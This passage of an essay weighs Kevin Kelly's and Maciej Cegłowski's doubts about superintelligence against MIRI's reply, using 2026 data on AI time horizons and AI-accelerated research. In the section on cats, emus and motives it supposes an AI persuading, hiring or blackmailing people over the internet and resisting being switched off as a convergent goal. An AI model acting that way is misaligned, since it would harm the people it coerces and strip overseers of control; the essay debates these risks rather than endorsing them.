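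A measure of the kind Kelly wanted now exists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI models try the same ones. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes people time t is

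P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If β were 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour ones. The horizon is therefore neither how long the model works nor how long a task anyone can trust it with.

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons on software tasks, measured by how long the tasks take a person, doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At the start of 2026 the longest was about five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,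 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, whereas Kelly wrote in 2017 that AIs were not getting twice as smart even every ten years.

The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people really take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

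Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

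Kelly could say in his defence that plotting the logarithm of the horizon instead of the hours gives something close to a straight line, much like Kurzweil's levels. Lewis has argued that no scale of AI capability has equal units, in which case neither plot is the true one. METR's series also starts in 2019, so Kelly may have been right about the evidence in 2017. The inputs have kept growing exponentially too, and the horizon would probably grow more slowly if spending on computing power levelled off. But on either plot, what a model can finish in practice has gone from seconds of human work to a week of it. Kaura had similarly replied to Kelly that even linear or irregular growth could outrun people's ability to follow it.

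The horizon's narrow range of tasks is a more serious limitation. METR chose tasks that require research and software engineering skills, and in January METR (2026) acknowledged that few of them were still too hard for the newest models. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and maths, but this is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear.

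### Thinkism

Kelly's last heresy is that intelligence is only one factor in progress. He calls the opposite belief "thinkism", the idea that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back, so a vastly intelligent machine could solve our hardest problems almost at once. He coined the word in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on The Technium, and much of his 2017 version of the argument repeats that post.

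Kelly argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain enough data and new experiments on living cells take time. Physicists who became a thousand times smarter but had no particle collider would learn nothing new about particles. Simulations are of limited help, because they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and somebody still has to test them against reality. Kelly says that inventing new minds also takes data and trial and error. He accepts that AI will significantly speed up science but denies that the results will be instant.

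A little arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose thinking takes a fraction f of the time in a research project and experiments take the rest. If thinking becomes s times faster and experiments e times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (f/s + (1 − f)/e)

Kelly in effect sets e at 1, meaning that better thinking doesn't speed up experiments. If thinking is half the work, even infinitely fast thinking then only doubles the pace. But if better thinking also makes experiments ten times faster, the limit rises from 2 times the original pace to 20 times.

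*Think Twice* argues for a large e on the grounds that a superintelligence could run experiments faster, run many in parallel, shrink them, and choose the most informative ones. Robots could already test 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. The essay also gives examples of people who failed to use what they had. The Romans could have built a hot-air balloon, and lenses existed for over two thousand years before anyone saw a cell through a microscope. More intelligence might have helped in these cases without new data.

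These are good reasons to think Kelly underestimates the speed-up, but the essay also exaggerates it. It describes a superintelligence having decades to think while a single human neuron fires. At the speed it assumes elsewhere, ten million times ours, that would be about 14 hours. A three-day cell culture would feel like 80,000 years. Faster thought makes waiting for cells a larger share of the research time, which is Kelly's point.

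Some early readers partly agreed with him. One observed that as a civilisation speeds up, its slowest parts hold it back, and that particle accelerators have no equivalent of Moore's law. Another thought that a ten-million-fold speed-up could transform the world, but that a machine able to do this might not want to.

Thinkism comes closest to being true in mathematics, where research doesn't have to wait for living cells. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The zeta function is a formula that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for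 Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community checked the code within a day and declared "full confidence" in it.

Alpöge guided Claude for months, so Claude did not do it alone or quickly. But in October OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results, most of them produced from a single prompt each. In the formula, f is close to 1 for mathematics, and computers also do the testing. Kelly's claim that problems need far more than intelligence is too broad, because it does not fit this case.

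Kelly's argument holds up better in the laboratory. A team that can test ten hypotheses a month will still test only ten if AI gives it fifty to choose from. Testing then limits how fast the research can go, much as he argued in 2008.

Better-chosen experiments would shorten that queue, and *Think Twice* relies on superintelligent machines to choose them. But AI evaluations are a kind of experiment, and the models of November 2026 designed none that METR's staff found useful.

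## Cegłowski's talk and the reply from MIRI

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and entrepreneur, gave the talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* at Web Camp Zagreb in Croatia on 29 October 2016, six months before Kelly's essay. Weird Things' *how to tame your superintelligent robot…* (2017) called it an unusual keynote for a web conference, where speakers usually promote a new tool. Cegłowski said he wanted to vaccinate his audience against Nick Bostrom's argument. He argued largely through jokes, so it is sometimes hard to tell how seriously he meant a particular argument.

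Matthew Graves of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, answered Cegłowski point by point. MIRI posted his *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* on 13 January 2017.

Cegłowski starts with six premises that he thinks Bostrom needs:

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, and electronics could in principle emulate it.
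3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still become several orders of magnitude smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would run at the speed of electronics and could redesign itself without having to learn everything again.
6. Whatever goals an AI had, it would want to improve itself.

Cegłowski mostly accepts the first four premises. Most of his eleven objections concern the last two, or steps that the list leaves out: that a very intelligent machine could get its way in the world, and that it would want something harmful. Graves thinks the sixth premise overstates Bostrom, who claims only that self-improvement, where feasible, would be useful for many goals.

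### Whether intelligence is a quantity

Cegłowski complains that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of people, command of language or accurate prediction, depending on the context. Without a definition, he says, nobody knows whether it is a quantity anyone could maximise. He adds that the human level might be a trade-off, and that a much smarter mind might sink into despair or spend all its time in contemplation.

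Graves replies that a vague word is less of a problem than one that changes its meaning partway through an argument. Suppose someone argued that an AI superb at designing AI would be superintelligent, and that a superintelligent AI could persuade anyone of anything. "Superintelligent" would mean skilled at engineering in the first step and skilled at persuasion in the second, so the conclusion would not follow. Graves knows of no place where Bostrom makes this mistake. He also thinks the argument works without the word "intelligence". Whatever makes people better than mice at building submarines and particle accelerators evolved for other purposes, and the brain has no separate module for each of these tasks.

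That deals with the vagueness, but skill at engineering still doesn't imply skill at persuasion. Bostrom answers that a machine good enough at designing minds could give itself any skill it lacked. The correlations between AI benchmarks make this somewhat more plausible, though a model's maths score is poor evidence of how persuasive it is.

### Cats, emus and the internet

Cegłowski says Stephen Hawking could know a great deal about cats and still be unable to get his own cat into a carrier. An AI on a server would be similarly limited at first, because it would have no body and would have to talk people into helping it. Einstein could have used force on his cat, but that has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might have won. Even organised groups can lose to less intelligent animals. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill emus that were damaging farms,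 and the emus defeated them by scattering.

Graves answers that in a modern economy an internet connection is enough. Software can trade shares, send emails, rent computers, copy its own code and hire people. To get a cat into a carrier, it could pay someone on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. People are also easier to influence with words than cats are, because they act on abstract ideas, so an AI could persuade, employ or blackmail them through text alone.

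Later developments favour Graves on this point. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots assistants browse the web, send emails and make purchases for their users. This shows that software can act without a body, but not that it could keep acting against people's wishes, since users decide which accounts to connect.

The emus are weak evidence too. The army had sent a handful of men with two machine guns, and hunters collecting bounties later killed far more birds. Graves argues more generally that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. He adds that geneticists can make male mosquitoes that father only sons. The sons inherit the trait, and eventually there are too few females to sustain the population. But people haven't eradicated mosquitoes, so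 superior intelligence doesn't guarantee a quick victory.

### Motives

Cegłowski rejects the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that intelligence doesn't determine goals. He expects complex minds to have complex motives, and thinks a machine built to make paperclips would more likely write poems about them or argue about them online than destroy the universe. He also describes his roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who spent his days smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft.

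Graves separates how well a machine predicts from what it values. In his example, an AI chooses between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory by the number of paperclips it expects from each plan:

expected paperclips = Σ P(outcome | plan) × paperclips in that outcome

The sum includes every possible outcome of the plan. If the factory has a 40% chance of making a million paperclips and otherwise makes none, it scores 400,000. The poems score zero. A more intelligent machine would estimate the probabilities better and think of better plans, but nothing in the sum would make it care about poetry. Graves compares this to a corporation that maximises its net present value, a simple aim that leads to much complicated planning.

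Such a mind is possible, but Graves argues that companies have no incentive to build one, because they profit from AI that solves more problems faster and wouldn't profit from the perfect World of Warcraft player. A company whose AI behaved like the roommate would presumably retrain it. Graves also says that maximising is easier to specify than laziness. That fits a program with a written objective better than the language models of 2026, which developers train on human writing and then by trial and error. Developers can't simply look up what goals have resulted from this training.

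The example of the roommate is less reassuring than it sounds, because staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal. Graves calls these convergent instrumental goals. Even the roommate needed electricity and an internet connection, and he would probably have objected if someone had cut them off. A modest goal gives a machine less reason to seize resources than an unlimited one does, so Graves wants research on how to build AI that pursues limited tasks.

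One of Cegłowski's eleven arguments, which he calls Slavic pessimism, supports the people he is criticising. He says that engineers can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of writing a flawless ethics for a self-improving machine on the first attempt. If somebody might build the machine anyway, that is a reason to worry more. Graves agrees that nobody should try to solve ethics in one go. He would rather have AIs that do limited tasks, have few side effects and accept correction. This lowers the standard engineers have to meet, but engineers who can't secure a webcam might still fail to meet it.

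### Whether AI can improve AI

No surgeon can find the part of the brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it and repeat the procedure. Cegłowski suspects that artificial minds will be as densely interconnected as ours. He pointed out in 2016 that AI was advancing through huge datasets, and that a trained network had no single part to tweak and could only be retrained on more data.

Graves thought software was different, because a program that found a more efficient way to do its arithmetic could patch itself and restart, or copy its code to make a "child". He conceded that the AI of the time might not lead to self-improvement, but said early safety research made sense even if superintelligence was a long way off.

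Cegłowski also argues that minds need a childhood. He says that more intelligent animals take longer to grow up, and that an AI would have to learn about people at the pace people live. Graves replies that a machine can gather experience from many places at once. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, will see 100,000 in twenty years, and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) treats that many in about 3.6 hours. A year of NHS data would hold nearly 50,000 years of medical experience.

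His other example is badly wrong. He guessed that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had played about as many training games as Lee. It had played millions against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for thirty years would finish about 110,000. The correct figure supports both men's arguments, since AlphaGo gathered experience far faster than a person could but also needed far more of it. Games can be repeated quickly, but a ten-year follow-up of patients takes ten years, no matter how many medical records a machine has read.

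Cegłowski names his last argument after the sitcom *Gilligan's Island*, whose castaways include a brilliant professor but can't build a boat. He says Intel's best designers would need centuries to make a microchip on a desert island, because the ability belongs to a whole civilisation. Graves thinks this favours the machines, because a server farm could run an Einstein on every computer, and each could pass its discoveries to the rest.

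Copying a language model has proved easier than pooling what its copies learn. Language models still did not learn on the job in early 2026, as Kelly noted, so one copy's discoveries have to reach the others through shared notes or a new round of training. A thousand copies of Intel's engineers would also still need a factory to make chips.

By late 2026 there was better evidence than analogies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of the research tasks given to the company's agents in October that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help, up from 23% in March. The results were uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI still describes humans as central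 to AI development.

The brain surgeon is therefore a poor analogy for the agents, which don't operate on their own networks. They write code and monitor training for later models, so they already help with the retraining that Cegłowski treated as a dead end for self-improvement.

The figures don't measure how much faster research is going. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so 46% isn't the agents' share of all the work. Even if it were, and the agents finished their share instantly, people would still have to do the other 54% at their usual pace, so research would go about 1.9 times as fast (1/0.54). For an explosion, the agents' share would have to keep growing, or the agents would have to speed up the people as well.

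According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. That counts against Cegłowski's view that AI advances only by using more data. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

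Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That result depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. In Bostrom's equation, growth runs away only if each gain raises the effort by a larger proportion than it raises the difficulty. A single doubling of pace could be the start of runaway growth or a one-off benefit.

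### The view from outside

Cegłowski has a second kind of argument for people who aren't convinced by his first eleven. He imagines visitors in robes coming to your door with an irrefutable case that a UFO is on its way. Someone taking the *inside view* judges their claim by its arguments, while someone taking the *outside view* judges it by what kind of claim it is and who holds it, including their robes, remote compound and habit of speaking in unison. Cegłowski borrows the underlying worry from Scott Alexander, who found one crank history after another convincing, although they contradicted each other. Alexander concluded that he was too easily persuaded to trust his own judgement of them.

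Cegłowski says that belief in superintelligence looks like a religion from the outside, much as Kelly compares it to a cargo cult. In Cegłowski's description, the machine is all-knowing and all-powerful, and either benevolent or the Devil. Believers must act urgently and need money, and he counts four ways in which superintelligence promises them immortality. He also accuses them of imitating the thing they fear. Bostrom lists skills an AI would need to take over the world, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation, and Cegłowski thinks some people in Silicon Valley use these as a checklist. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI.

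His charge of grandiosity concerns expected-value calculations. If the future could hold 10^30 lives, then a one in 10^18 chance of saving it saves 10^12 lives on average, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. By that measure, malaria and war matter far less. Cegłowski is right to distrust such calculations, because nobody can tell a chance of one in 10^18 from one in 10^25. But the worry about AI doesn't depend on them. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive means about 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. The question is then whether 1% is a reasonable figure, and religion has no bearing on that.

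Graves mainly objects that outside arguments work equally well against unusual claims that are true. A clown looks the same whether he says that 2 + 2 is 4 or 5. Many people wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, people taking the outside view would have dismissed him.

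Bayes' rule gives a way to check this:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

As Graves says, if believers would look equally strange whether right or wrong, the fraction is 1 and their strangeness doesn't change the odds. But the outside view also helps set the starting odds and judge how much being convinced by an argument should count. Suppose one such prophecy in a thousand comes true, and a clever speaker can convince you of every true prophecy and half of the false ones. Being convinced then only doubles the odds, from 1 to 999 to 2 to 999. Someone who can't tell good long arguments from bad ones should hardly change their mind when one convinces them.

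I think this is the best defence of Cegłowski's caution, and it is weaker now than when he spoke.

Measurements of what AI can do don't depend on how eloquently anyone argues. In 2016, Cegłowski could fairly compare AI risk to string theory, as something fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the day. Experiments can now test at least the claim that AI could speed up its own development.

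The starting odds also depend on which earlier warnings the warnings about AI are compared with. Doomsday cults have a terrible record, but Cegłowski opens his talk with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They too feared a runaway reaction that would end the world, and he calls their concern legitimate. They calculated a satisfactory margin of safety, but nobody has an equally reliable calculation for AI.

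Newport has since made a similar outside argument. He says people spent so many years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived that, after ChatGPT, they began asking what would happen *when* it did. He compares them to scientists designing fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining how anyone would clone one. Even if his history is accurate, the forecast that superintelligence will arrive could still be correct. A commenter replied that talks about fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning the animal and disagreed mainly about the date. Newport also made an inside argument, that the best coding models struggled to go beyond basic demos. The week-long software tasks in METR's November 2026 results have made that claim outdated.

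### Surveillance and present harms

Cegłowski worries most about the present, in which companies are putting microphones in people's homes and training neural networks on the data. He thinks the people who run this system of social control are too distracted by a crazy idea to deal with it. He likens them to bomb-makers so absorbed in whether the atmosphere would burn that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons.

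Graves expects attention to one danger of AI to draw attention to others, and says the harder long-term problems need an earlier start. Neither man offers any data on how concern about one danger affects concern about others. If fear of superintelligence crowds out concern about surveillance, that is a reason to divide attention differently, but it doesn't affect whether superintelligence is possible. Graves also doubts that believing in the risk makes anyone more eager to collect data, since companies building AI want the data anyway.

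### Cegłowski and Kelly compared

The blog Boing Boing recommended Kelly and Cegłowski in separate posts. In December 2016, a science-fiction writer wrote there about Cegłowski's talk and argued that readers should see the story of AI as a way for a rich minority to make economic division look natural. Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly* lists Kelly's five assumptions and five heresies without mentioning Cegłowski. The blog returned to the talk in June 2026 with *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*

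Kelly and Cegłowski both call belief in superhuman AI religious, and both doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. They also agree that a mind can't learn everything by thinking quickly. Kelly calls the opposite view thinkism, and Cegłowski illustrates the point with childhood.

Kelly and Cegłowski disagree about the upper limit of intelligence. Kelly asks why it shouldn't be at or near our own level. Cegłowski says there is no reason to assume we are anywhere near it, and that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. He compares us to someone who has seen a cheetah and can't imagine a motorcycle. These multiples assume that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, which he questions a few minutes later. Because he allows for much smarter minds, progress in AI would weaken his position less than Kelly's. Even if machines surpassed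 us at nearly everything, he could still argue that they would not improve themselves explosively or take control.

Kelly is more open than Cegłowski to the work of an institute like MIRI. He considers superhuman AI a remote risk but supports engineers who try to give machines values that match ours, so long as policy isn't based on the risk. Cegłowski thinks the worry itself does harm, because of the people it attracts and the problems it leads them to neglect, so his view leaves hardly any room for such an institute.
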